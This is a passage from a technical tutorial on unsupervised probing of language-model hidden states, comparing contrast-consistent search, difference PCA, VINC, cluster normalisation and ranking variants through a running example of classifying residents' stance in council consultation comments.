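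Canavan and colleagues mention, but did not test, the partial remedy of labeling the training data roughly with a weak classifier and resampling it until the two groups are about equal. The council could get these labels by plain prompting. Any errors in the labels would carry over into the resampled data, so if the model labeled anger as opposition, the training set would be balanced by tone rather than stance.

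### High accuracy with a poor loss

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy but not loss on test examples. Roger measured the test loss for *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, using the same models and datasets as in his suffix tests. The heads had high accuracy, but their loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than a head that ignores the text can achieve.

Because of the averaging step, the head can have a high loss and still be accurate. Suppose it gives a supporter's comment (0.99, 0.90). Both of these contradictory endings get a high probability, so the loss is $0.89^2 + 0.90^2 \approx 1.60$. But the average of 0.99 and $1 - 0.90$ is 0.545, which is above 0.5, so the reading is still "for". If two supporters out of ten people get these probabilities and the head is perfect on the other eight, the mean loss is 0.32 and the accuracy is 100%. Roger found this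 pattern in the test data. The head often gave both endings a high probability or both a low one, but the right ending usually got the higher of the two.

Roger attributes the high loss to overfitting. A histogram in the original paper showed mostly decisive predictions, but it came from the training data. Roger's histogram of the test data had an extra bump around 0.5, where the two probabilities contradicted each other. The dataset, COPA, has only 300 training questions, while each UnifiedQA hidden state contains 1,024 numbers. With so few questions per weight, a head can reach a low training loss by fitting chance patterns in the training set. Switching off AdamW's default shrinking of the weights made the test loss much worse. The council would face the same risk with 3,000 comments and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

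Burns replied under the post that the histogram should have been labelled as training data, and that he and his co-author had corrected this. He did not think the distinction between training and test data was essential, because the method needs no labels, so anyone who wants to classify new examples can add them to the training set. He regards CCS as a way of finding two clusters, and for that purpose accuracy matters much more than loss. Another commenter objected that most papers on unsupervised learning use a test set, and cited the gap Roger found as a reason to do so.

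Burns is right that the council doesn't need its head to work on unseen comments, because it can train on all 3,000. But he prefers to judge the head by accuracy, which the council can't measure without labels. It can measure only the loss, and a low loss on the training comments may reflect overfitting. The council could hold back a few hundred comments and compute the loss on those, which would at least show whether the head's outputs are inconsistent. If the held-out loss is above 0.20, the readings may still be right, but the council should not treat a value such as 0.9 as a 90% chance that the resident is in favour.

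### Different seeds, different heads

Schouten and Bloem measured how much the accuracy of CCS depends on its random starting weights. They trained CCS with the symmetric loss on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, using 30 seeds for each of nine datasets. They took hidden states either from the answer or from a full stop placed after it. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation across seeds, both in percentage points.

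| Dataset | At the answer | At the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| City locations | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank (inference) | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI (inference) | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE (inference) | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

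For simple facts and for sentiment, the seed hardly matters at the answer token. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it matters a great deal. Schouten and Bloem also give ranges, and at the answer token the SNLI heads ran from 49% to 90% with a median of 86%. A typical head worked well, while an unlucky one was no better than a coin toss. COPA and RTE failed more uniformly, with a best result of 68% on COPA and 61% on RTE. (The ranges seem to come from a separate set of runs. For EntailmentBank at the answer token, the lowest accuracy in the range is 84%, which is above the mean of 79% in the table.)

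Restarting would help with a dataset like SNLI if the heads with the lowest loss are also the accurate ones, but it would do little for one like RTE, where even the best seed gave a poor head. Stance could resemble either sentiment or inference in this respect, and which one may vary by comment. "I fully support this" is close to a review, while the comment about the boss and email requires inference.

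The council can check for this kind of instability without labels by training ten heads, reversing any that point the opposite way, and counting how often they give the same reading. It can also compare the readout directions. Roger did this with ten seeds and found that CCS reached roughly the same direction each time on datasets where it was accurate. He counted a cosine similarity of 0.4 as fairly high, which is reasonable because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about ±0.03. If the heads disagree on many comments, the council should not rely on any one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because heads that all read tone would also agree.

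## Finding the direction in closed form

CCS starts from random weights, and on some datasets the result depends on them. The council can avoid this by computing the readout direction with a fixed formula (a closed-form solution), which always gives the same direction for the same comments.

### Subtracting before looking for variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Among the council's 6,000 hidden states, that direction would probably reflect the topic or length of the comments. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract one member of each pair from the other first:

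$$d_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)$$

Taking the difference $d_i$ between the two members of a pair cancels whatever they share. Difference PCA uses the direction of greatest variance among the $d_i$ as the readout direction $w$, and the sign of $w \cdot d_i$ gives the reading. This $w$ is the leading eigenvector of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix rescales without rotating, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which here equals the variance of the differences along $w$.

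Suppose that, after normalisation, the hidden states vary along only two axes, topic and stance. On the topic axis, both members of a pair sit at +3 if the comment is about childcare and at −3 if it is about opening hours. On the stance axis, a supporter's comment sits at +1 with "for" and −1 with "against", and an opponent's has the reverse. Both topics and both stances are equally common, and topic is unrelated to stance.

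Ordinary PCA picks the topic axis, because the variance is 9 along that axis and 1 along the stance axis. In the differences, topic cancels out and stance takes the values +2 and −2, which gives a variance of 4, so difference PCA picks the stance axis.

Suppose a third axis, unrelated to the other two, has the value +2 for one member of each pair and −2 for the other. It might record whether the answer repeats a word from the comment. The differences along this axis are ±4, with a variance of 16, so difference PCA picks it and gets the stance right for only half the comments.

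Even topic can survive the subtraction, through combined features like the one Marks found for "Alice" and "not". For example, a feature might record whether exactly one of "about childcare" and "ends in 'for'" is true. Its value differs between the two members of every pair, so subtraction does not remove it. *Discussion challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge* suggests that models encode such combinations because later layers can then compute any yes-or-no function of the two original features linearly.

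Farquhar and colleagues also applied k-means clustering to the differences. With two clusters, k-means starts from two random centres, assigns each $d_i$ to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the three-axis example, the differences fall on the four corners of a rectangle, (±2, ±4). The tightest grouping splits them by the third axis, but a split by stance is also stable, so k-means can end at either one depending on its starting centres. In all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, k-means performed similarly to difference PCA.

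The bias toward large features also appears in real data. Anthropic reported in 2026 that when a classifier could use either of two features, most of the methods tested found the more salient one rather than the one named in the prompt.

### Do the pairs or the loss do the work?

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with difference PCA and with a search for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. This search minimises the variance within the clusters relative to the total variance, so the scale of a direction doesn't matter, but the search needs random starting points.

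| Model | CCS | Difference PCA | Clump search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| T5 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| Mean of these five | 71.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 77.6% | 65.3% | 79.0% |

Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, concludes that most of the accuracy of CCS comes from the contrast pairs and little from the CCS loss. He reports that difference PCA reaches 97% of the accuracy of CCS, using a slightly lower figure than the one in the table. This ratio makes the two methods look closer than they are, because guessing already gets 50%. Above that baseline, difference PCA achieves about 95% of the gain from CCS (20.1 of 21.2 points), which still supports his conclusion. On T0,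 however, it trails CCS by 12 points.

The idea predates CCS. Emmons cites Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who applied PCA to ten differences between word vectors, such as "she" minus "he". The first component accounted for most of the variance, and they used it as a direction for gender. Emmons worries that they may have picked favourable examples.

He also gives a derivation, which he credits to Nora Belrose, that explains why the methods perform so similarly. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of the "for" and "against" texts onto some direction. Both have a mean of zero after normalisation, so

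$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The squares reward large projections, much as the confidence loss does, and the last term rewards opposite signs within a pair, much as the consistency loss does. In the example, the topic axis scores $9 + 9 - 18 = 0$, the stance axis $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$, and the third axis $4 + 4 + 8 = 16$.

A commenter on Emmons's post was unsure what to make of this resemblance but suggested that the choice of loss might matter more for features with less of this structure. The derivation shows that difference PCA already rewards consistency. Its good results therefore show only that the particular penalties in CCS add little to difference PCA, not that consistency is unimportant.

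Emmons suggests that CCS may do slightly better than difference PCA because only CCS has a bias term. This seems unlikely because the bias cancels in the final reading, though the bias could still affect which direction training finds.

Farquhar and colleagues checked how often CCS and difference PCA gave the same answer. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated errors, they agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of examples. In every case, CCS and difference PCA agreed more often than unrelated errors would predict. But that level is easy to exceed, since any two reasonable methods tend to fail on the same hard examples. Farquhar and colleagues also say that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely, which is true of ordinary PCA but not of PCA on the differences.

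### Which half of the loss matters

Schouten and Bloem trained heads on each half of the CCS loss separately. They used Llama-2-7B and the five datasets on which CCS had worked well. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
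| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| City locations | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

The confidence loss alone nearly matches CCS. Schouten and Bloem used the symmetric loss and heads without a bias, so the heads could not give every text a probability near zero.

The confidence loss seems to do more than stop the head from outputting 0.5 everywhere, because other ways of preventing that did not make the consistency loss work without it. Schouten and Bloem tried fixing the length of $w$ at one, removing directions along which the training data did not vary, and doing both. With both changes, accuracy on IMDB reviews was 58%.

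They argue that this happens because the confidence loss pulls the head towards directions of high variance. If the length of $w$ is fixed, only a large projection can produce a probability far from 0.5. On IMDB reviews, heads trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the hidden states, while those trained on the consistency loss alone had almost no overlap with the leading components.

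The three axes show the same pull. With weights of length one and no bias, the losses are:

| Axis | Consistency | Confidence (symmetric) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, same ±3 | 0.819 | 0.002 | 0.821 |
| Stance, opposite ±1 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Third, opposite ±2 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Minimizing the confidence loss alone would give the topic direction here. This worked better on the real datasets, probably because swapping the answer word makes the intended feature one of the largest sources of variance, especially at the answer token.

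The consistency loss has the opposite weakness. It is close to zero along any direction where the hidden states barely vary, because all the probabilities there are close to 0.5. Schouten and Bloem therefore argue for relative contrast consistency, which requires the sum of the two projections to be small compared with how much the projections vary.

### Two eigenproblems

Relative consistency leads to a closed-form solution. Let the rows of $D$ be the differences $d_i$, and let $X$ contain all the normalised hidden states, with two rows per comment. Schouten and Bloem compare the variance in $D$ with the variance in $X$, either by subtraction or by division:

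$$(D^\top D - X^\top X)\,w = \mu w \qquad\qquad D^\top D\,w = \omega\, X^\top X\,w$$

In both forms, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the readout direction. Starting from the sums of the pairs instead of their differences gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order. (As a result, neither form can distinguish the best direction for classifying texts from the direction in which to shift a hidden state to reverse its answer.)

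The table gives the score of each axis under each method, averaged over comments.

| Axis | Ordinary PCA | Difference PCA | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, same ±3 | 9 | 0 | −18 | 0 |
| Stance, opposite ±1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third, opposite ±2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The difference form still selects the third axis because its score grows with size. The ratio form scores stance at $4/2$ and the third axis at $16/8$, so they tie at 2. Any mixture of the two also scores 2, so the equation alone doesn't determine a single direction.

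If both members of a pair vary equally along an axis, the ratio is one minus the correlation between their projections. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the projections are exact opposites. In real data, small departures from exact opposition would break the tie between axes that otherwise reach this maximum, and these departures need not be related to stance.

The ratio form does remove the problem of unequal group sizes. If 90% of residents support the proposal, the variance of stance in the differences falls from 4 to 1.44, so difference PCA is more likely to pick a direction other than stance, but the ratio stays at 2.

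It also overfits more easily. With 3,000 comments and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, at least 1,097 independent directions make the members of every pair exact opposites, because there are more weights than pairs. To prevent this, the council would have to either add a penalty on the weights or first reduce the hidden states to a few hundred principal components, which again favours large features.

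Both forms matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable. On SNLI, at the answer token, the difference form reached 82% and the ratio form 73%, compared with the CCS median of 86%. On RTE, both scored 50%. A closed-form solution therefore removes the dependence on the random seed, but it isn't always better than a typical CCS run and doesn't help when the dataset is the problem.

Compared with difference PCA, the difference form had a clear advantage at the full stop after the answer:

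| Dataset | Difference PCA | Difference form | Best of the top five difference components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 93% | 94% (fourth) |
| City locations | 51% | 99% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 92% (second) |

Difference PCA had found a good direction each time but ranked another one above it. Schouten and Bloem think the top component probably had high overall variance. Suppose the members of each pair vary independently by ±2 along some axis. Their differences have a variance of 8, twice that of stance, so difference PCA ranks this axis above stance. The difference form subtracts the members' own variances, 4 each, so the axis scores zero.

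### Reading the eigenvalues

An eigenproblem produces a full list of directions, each with its own eigenvalue. If the pairs differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on SNLI, and generally on the datasets where CCS was less reliable.

COPA, the cause-and-effect dataset, had two large eigenvalues. The top direction followed sentiment, while the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS seed. In the three-axis example, the difference form gives 8, 2 and −18. The council would see from the two positive values that the endings differ in two ways, but would not know which of them is stance.

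A large gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because features that always occur together merge into one direction. If the third axis always had the same sign as stance, the eigenvalues for these two axes would become 10 and 0. The gap would be perfect, but the direction would give the third axis twice the weight of stance. It would classify the current comments correctly but fail on any later comment where the two had opposite signs.

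### Between difference PCA and consistency

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) explain the behaviour of CCS through the shape of the sigmoid function. Totals of 1 and −1 give a pair probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Totals of 5 and 3 are just as far apart but give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95. To separate the probabilities, CCS therefore has to move each pair's totals apart and keep their midpoint near zero.

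Their midpoint-displacement loss makes this trade-off explicit:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the mean square of the difference between the two projections, $\sigma_m^2$ is the mean square of their sum, and $w$ has length one. At $\lambda = 0$, minimising the loss is the same as difference PCA. At $\lambda = 1$, only consistency affects the loss. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the solution matches that of Schouten and Bloem's difference form. The loss is quadratic in $w$, so every value of $\lambda$ has a closed-form solution.

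Fry and colleagues tested the loss on five datasets, using DeBERTa, GPT-Neo, and UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder. The table gives the average accuracy and how closely each direction matched those found by CCS.

| Method | Accuracy | Cosine similarity to CCS |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 (between runs) |
| Midpoint-displacement, $\lambda$ chosen to match CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| Midpoint-displacement, $\lambda$ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
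| Difference PCA | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Random heads | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Heads trained with labels | 86.7% | 0.36 |

A similarity of 0.63 is strong evidence that the loss captures much of what CCS optimises. The gain in accuracy is less useful, because choosing $\lambda$ required labels. Fry and colleagues agree with Emmons that the pairs matter more than the exact loss. The averages hide large differences between models, though, with difference PCA about 9 points better than CCS on DeBERTa and about 8 points worse on UnifiedQA's decoder.

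CCS and difference PCA often give the same answers even though their directions have low cosine similarity. If stance appears equally on two perpendicular axes, a head that reads only the first axis gives the same readings as a head that reads only the second. Roger found more than 20 perpendicular directions with accuracy similar to CCS on most datasets. A low cosine similarity between two heads therefore does not prove that they track different concepts.

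### More than one direction

Researchers sometimes want the extra directions. Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that a model represents truth and negation together in a shared subspace of a few dimensions. Schouten and Bloem reproduced this result with statements about the locations of cities. They wrote four versions of each statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true because it negates a false statement.

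Four versions form six pairs, and Schouten and Bloem put the differences from all six into one matrix $D$. On held-out statements, the first eigenvector separated true from false, the second separated statements naming the right country from those naming a wrong one (regardless of "not"), and the third separated negated from unnegated statements. Four points can vary in at most three directions around their mean, so finding three is expected for a single city. The result is informative because the same three directions worked across cities and matched features with a clear meaning.

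The council could use a similar design to separate stance from other properties. For each comment, it would ask whether the resident is for or against a four-day week, and whether the resident is for or against keeping the five-day week. It would compute the "for" minus "against" difference for each question, then subtract the second difference from the first. A supporter of the four-day week fits "for" in the first question and "against" in the second, so the stance effects add up. An angry comment may fit "against" in both questions, and a comment containing the word "against" repeats that answer in both, so these effects cancel. They cancel completely only if tone and repeated words have the same effect on the model in both questions.

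## Regularisers and invariance constraints

Extra constraints can exclude some of the directions that satisfy the training objective without tracking stance. Some constraints limit the head's weights, which makes it harder to fit chance patterns in the training comments. Others require the score to stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the template.

### Limits on the weights

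Weight decay adds $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. AdamW shrinks the weights by default, which has much the same effect. CCS needs some limit on the weights because the sigmoid reaches 0 or 1 only for inputs of infinite magnitude, so a head that separates the pairs can always lower its loss by enlarging its weights.

Weight decay penalises directions that need very large weights, but it favours large features. In the three-axis example, the two endings sit at ±1 on the stance axis and ±2 on the unrelated third axis. A probability of 0.95 requires a weighted sum of about 3, which takes a weight of 3 on stance or 1.5 on the third axis. The penalties are $9\lambda$ and $2.25\lambda$, so the penalty for using stance is four times as large.

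Fixing the length of $w$ at one excludes the head whose weights are all zero. The head can still output 0.5 for every training comment if $w$ points in a direction along which the training data do not vary. Small datasets have many such directions. If the council trained on only 300 comments, it would have 600 hidden states, which could vary in at most 598 independent directions after the two means were subtracted. Each state has 4,096 numbers, so at least 3,498 independent directions would have no variation. A weight along one of them has no effect on the training outputs but can change the score of a later comment.

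The council can delete these directions after finding them with a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. When Schouten and Bloem combined this step with unit-length weights, the accuracy of full CCS changed by at most one point on each of their five datasets. The two constraints exclude only the head that outputs 0.5 for every input, and the confidence loss already excludes it.

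A low-rank constraint keeps only the few hundred directions with the most variance, so it removes directions with slight variation as well as those with none. It still keeps any competing feature with high variance, and it removes stance itself if the model stores stance in a direction with little variance.

Using a linear head is also a constraint. Burns and colleagues remark that non-linear heads can work too. But for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a head with 64 hidden units would have 262,273 learned values, compared with 4,097 for a linear head, which would give it many more ways to reach a low loss without tracking stance.

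### Why small datasets invite fits to noise

With only 300 comments, any division into two groups, even a random one, has some choice of weights that fits it with a loss close to zero, unless the hidden states happen to be linearly dependent. Such a fit often puts large weights on directions along which the hidden states barely vary.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain this preference for heads trained with labels. They study regression heads, which predict a number by minimising the squared error, with or without weight decay (ridge regression). Along each principal component $v$ of the hidden states, the fitted weight is

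$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the component and the target in the training data, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along the component, and $n$ is the number of examples. Even if the component is unrelated to the target, the measured covariance has a typical size of $\sigma_v \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, dividing by $\sigma_v^2$ gives a typical weight of $\sigma_f / (\sigma_v \sqrt{n})$, which grows as $\sigma_v$ shrinks.

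For 3,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of one, the typical weights on two irrelevant components are:

| Standard deviation along the component | No penalty | $\lambda/n = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.0002 |

Without the penalty, the component that varies a thousand times less than the other gets a thousand times more weight, so both contribute equally to the scores. Each irrelevant component accounts for about $1/n$ of the variance of the target, so $d$ of them account for about $d/n$, and the fit becomes perfect when $d$ reaches $n$.

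Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of named people. They used 8,000 prompts and took the layer 8 hidden state at the last token of the name. To check whether the model used a direction, they replaced one person's value along it with another's, then compared the decade the model predicted with the second person's decade. For reference, they also trained a direction on the results of such swaps.

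| Direction | Prediction error in training | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The unpenalised head predicted birth years best, but swapping values along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The direction trained on swaps was 26° from the penalised direction and 85° from the unpenalised one.

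Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts. The unpenalised head's error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the penalised head's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Sampling noise seems enough to explain the unpenalised head's rise. In standard least-squares theory, held-out error exceeds training error by a factor of about $1/(1 - d/n)^2$. With $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $n = 6{,}400$ examples, that factor is 7.7, and the observed factor was 7.6.

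The problem does not always show up on held-out data. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small four-layer model trained on sequences of symbols from a known random process. The unpenalised head had about a tenth of the penalised head's error on held-out sequences (0.0004 against 0.0049), but shifting the hidden states along its directions had almost no effect on the model's output.

In Llama, the penalised head put little weight on the top principal component, even though that component's variance was 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the head's own direction. Under a very strong penalty, each feature's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target, so a large feature unrelated to birth year gets no weight. The council's head lacks this protection because it has no labels, so weight decay moves it away from low-variance noise and towards whatever large feature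 satisfies the loss.

The evidence comes from one language model, a numerical target and least-squares regression, whereas CCS uses a sigmoid. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the swap error, which can only be computed with known birth years. The council could instead use the loss on held-out comments, but that loss would be just as low for a head that tracks tone. Emneby and colleagues had more prompts (8,000) than dimensions (4,096), so having more examples than weights does not by itself make a fit safe.

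### Rewording the template

The council could ask "Is the resident for or against a four-day working week?" or "Does the resident support or oppose a four-day working week?" The resident's stance doesn't depend on the wording, so a head that reads stance should give each comment roughly the same score for both questions. This requirement is called paraphrase invariance.

In spring 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI, a research group, built the requirement into difference PCA. They named the method VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. For a direction $w$ of length one, let $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ be the projections of the two members of pair $i$ under template $j$, and let $u_i^+$ and $u_i^-$ be their averages over the templates. VINC maximises

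$$\alpha\left[\text{Var}(u^+) + \text{Var}(u^-)\right] - 2\gamma\,\text{Cov}(u^+, u^-) - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{Var}_j(z_{ij}^+) + \text{Var}_j(z_{ij}^-)\right]$$

As in difference PCA, the $\alpha$ term (variance) rewards large projections and the $\gamma$ term (negative covariance) rewards opposite scores for the two endings. The new $\beta$ term penalises scores that change with the template. All three are quadratic in $w$, so the solution is again the leading eigenvector of a matrix. With $\alpha = \gamma$ and $\beta = 0$, the method reduces to difference PCA on states averaged over templates.

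The invariance penalty would be useless on its own because it is lowest when nothing changes the score. It therefore favours a direction along which all the hidden states are equal, which gives every comment the same score, a failure known as collapse. Fixing the length of $w$ does not prevent collapse, but the other two terms do, because neither rewards a constant score.

Suppose the council uses both wordings and the hidden states vary along four axes. A hidden state moves along the repeated-word axis when an answer repeats a word from the comment. In this example, that happens with "for" and "against" but not with "support" and "oppose". The table sets all three coefficients to one.

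| Axis | "For or against" | "Support or oppose" | Variance | Negative covariance | Invariance penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | ±1 | ±1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Repeated word | ±2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tone | ±2 | ±2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| No variation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first template alone, difference PCA would rank the repeated word above stance. Averaging over the templates makes the two score equally, and adding the invariance penalty ranks stance higher. Tone still ranks well above both, because an angry comment is equally angry under either wording.

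EleutherAI evaluated VINC on the models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023), which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". EleutherAI trained heads on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the heads could identify the right answers to harder questions with Bob. The target concept was truth, and this version of VINC could also use labels.

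EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for difference PCA and 0.63 for a direction computed from labels as the difference between the mean states of true and false answers. Paraphrase invariance seemed slightly useful at most. The variance term helped, which the team had not expected because the term has no logical justification. The negative-covariance term, which encodes the contradiction between the two endings, lowered the average AUROC across layers.

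This may be because the heads read the answer token, while the models were fine-tuned only on text up to the end of the question. It would therefore be too early to drop the negative-covariance term for stance. VINC is also still in use. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) make it the default in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for heads trained without labels, and note that it trains faster than CCS.

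### Normalising within clusters

Tone and similar properties survive rewording because they belong to the comment. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, try to remove such properties before training the head. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the two hidden states of each contrast pair.
2. Group the averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without being told how many to expect.
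3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, separately for each of the two endings.
4. Train CCS or compute difference PCA on the result.

The formula from the discussion of normalisation shows why this can work. The two states of comment $i$ are $t_i \pm a \pm s_i f \pm b_i g$, where $s_i$ is the stance and $b_i$ is a competing property. Averaging the pair leaves only the shared part $t_i$. If comments with similar $t_i$ have the same $b_i$, $b_i$ is constant within each cluster, and subtracting the cluster's means removes it. Stance remains as long as each cluster contains both supporters and opponents.

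Laurito and colleagues inserted distractors into film reviews and tried to read sentiment from Mistral-7B. In one experiment, they added one of two random words, such as "banana" or "shed", after the answer. In another, the prompt stated a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional expert, Alice. The table gives average accuracy with the usual normalisation and with normalisation by cluster.

| Distractor | Method | Usual | By cluster | Supervised ceiling |
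|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | Difference PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Difference PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The gains with random words are large, and the method usually helped on five other models. But a random word is close to an ideal case for the method, because it splits the texts into two groups that have nothing to do with sentiment. The benefit was smaller for Alice's opinion, and on one model, Phi-2, heads did worse with clustering than without it.

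Clustering also does not prevent a prompt from changing the feature itself, which can happen whether or not clustering is used. When Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge factual claims, telling it to take each claim literally and check it carefully raised the accuracy of difference PCA from 66% to 79%, with or without clustering.

The method assumes that the average of a pair's hidden states contains no information about the concept. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. The assumption is doubtful for stance because both members of a pair contain the whole comment. If the comment includes "I fully support this", the model may encode that support in both hidden states, and therefore in their average.

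The clusters could then form by stance. If each were 90% supporters or 90% opponents, the variance of $s_i$ within clusters would be 0.36, down from 1 in a balanced dataset. If every cluster contained only one side, stance would not vary within clusters, and the head would have to fit something else. The film reviews could have had the same problem, since both members of a pair contain the whole review, but the planted distractors presumably dominated the clustering. Before using the method, the council should read some comments from each cluster to check that both sides appear.

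### Ranking comments by degree of support

CCS pushes the probability towards one both for a resident who strongly supports a four-day week and for one who thinks it "worth a try", which obscures the difference between them. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted CCS to rank items instead, in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*.

In the versions that worked best, each item appears in a single text with no opposite ending, such as "The size of Canada is", and the head gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The margin version then compares every two items A and B:

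$$\min\left(\max(0,\, s_A - s_B + m),\; \max(0,\, s_B - s_A + m)\right)$$

This expression equals $\max(0,\, m - |s_A - s_B|)$, so it penalises any two items whose scores differ by less than the margin $m$, regardless of which scores higher. It rules out a constant score. But any direction that spreads the items widely can satisfy it, including one that tracks a comment's length or anger. The contrast pairs at least cancelled what their two endings share, which this loss does not do.

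The margin also limits how many items can be compared at once. Stoehr and colleagues set it to 0.2, and only six scores between 0 and 1 can all be at least 0.2 apart. The council would have to train on small groups of comments or choose a much smaller margin.

Another version takes three items at a time and requires the first to be clearly closer to the second than to the third. It needs an extra term to keep the two closer items from getting the same score. A third version ranks the items without ties. This suits countries ranked by size but not 3,000 comments, hundreds of which may be equally supportive.

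The test closest to stance used 805 sets of about five reviews, with each set covering one company. Stoehr and colleagues call the task ranking by stance, but the correct order comes from the reviewers' ratings, so it is closer to ranking by sentiment. Across all six of their datasets, the heads generally ordered items better than prompting did on two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, but the gap narrowed on the larger MPT-7B. The three-item version did best.

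These accuracies should be compared with a baseline above 50%, because Stoehr and colleagues reversed a ranking whenever that improved its score. If they did so separately for each set, a random order of five reviews would get about 66% of the comparisons right on average.

They argue that competing features matter less for their method because they mainly want accurate rankings and test the heads on unseen ones. That is reasonable when ratings are available to measure accuracy. The council has no ratings, and a ranking by anger would look just as orderly as a ranking by support.

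### The boss's opinion

A head can satisfy all these constraints without tracking the resident's own opinion, as the comment about the boss and email shows. Suppose the head tracks whichever opinion a comment states most openly. That is usually the resident's, but here it is the boss's opposition. The head might give "for" a probability of 0.05 and "against" 0.95, which is both consistent and confident.

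An openly stated opinion is probably a large feature, so weight decay and a low-rank constraint would not remove it. Removing directions that do not vary between comments would not remove it either, because the opinion does vary. A linear head of length one can still detect it if the model stores it along a direction. Rewording the template does not help, because what the boss said stays the same. Asking instead whether the resident wants to keep the five-day week would not help either, because the boss opposes the change and supports keeping the five-day week. A ranking would place the comment near the opposed end.

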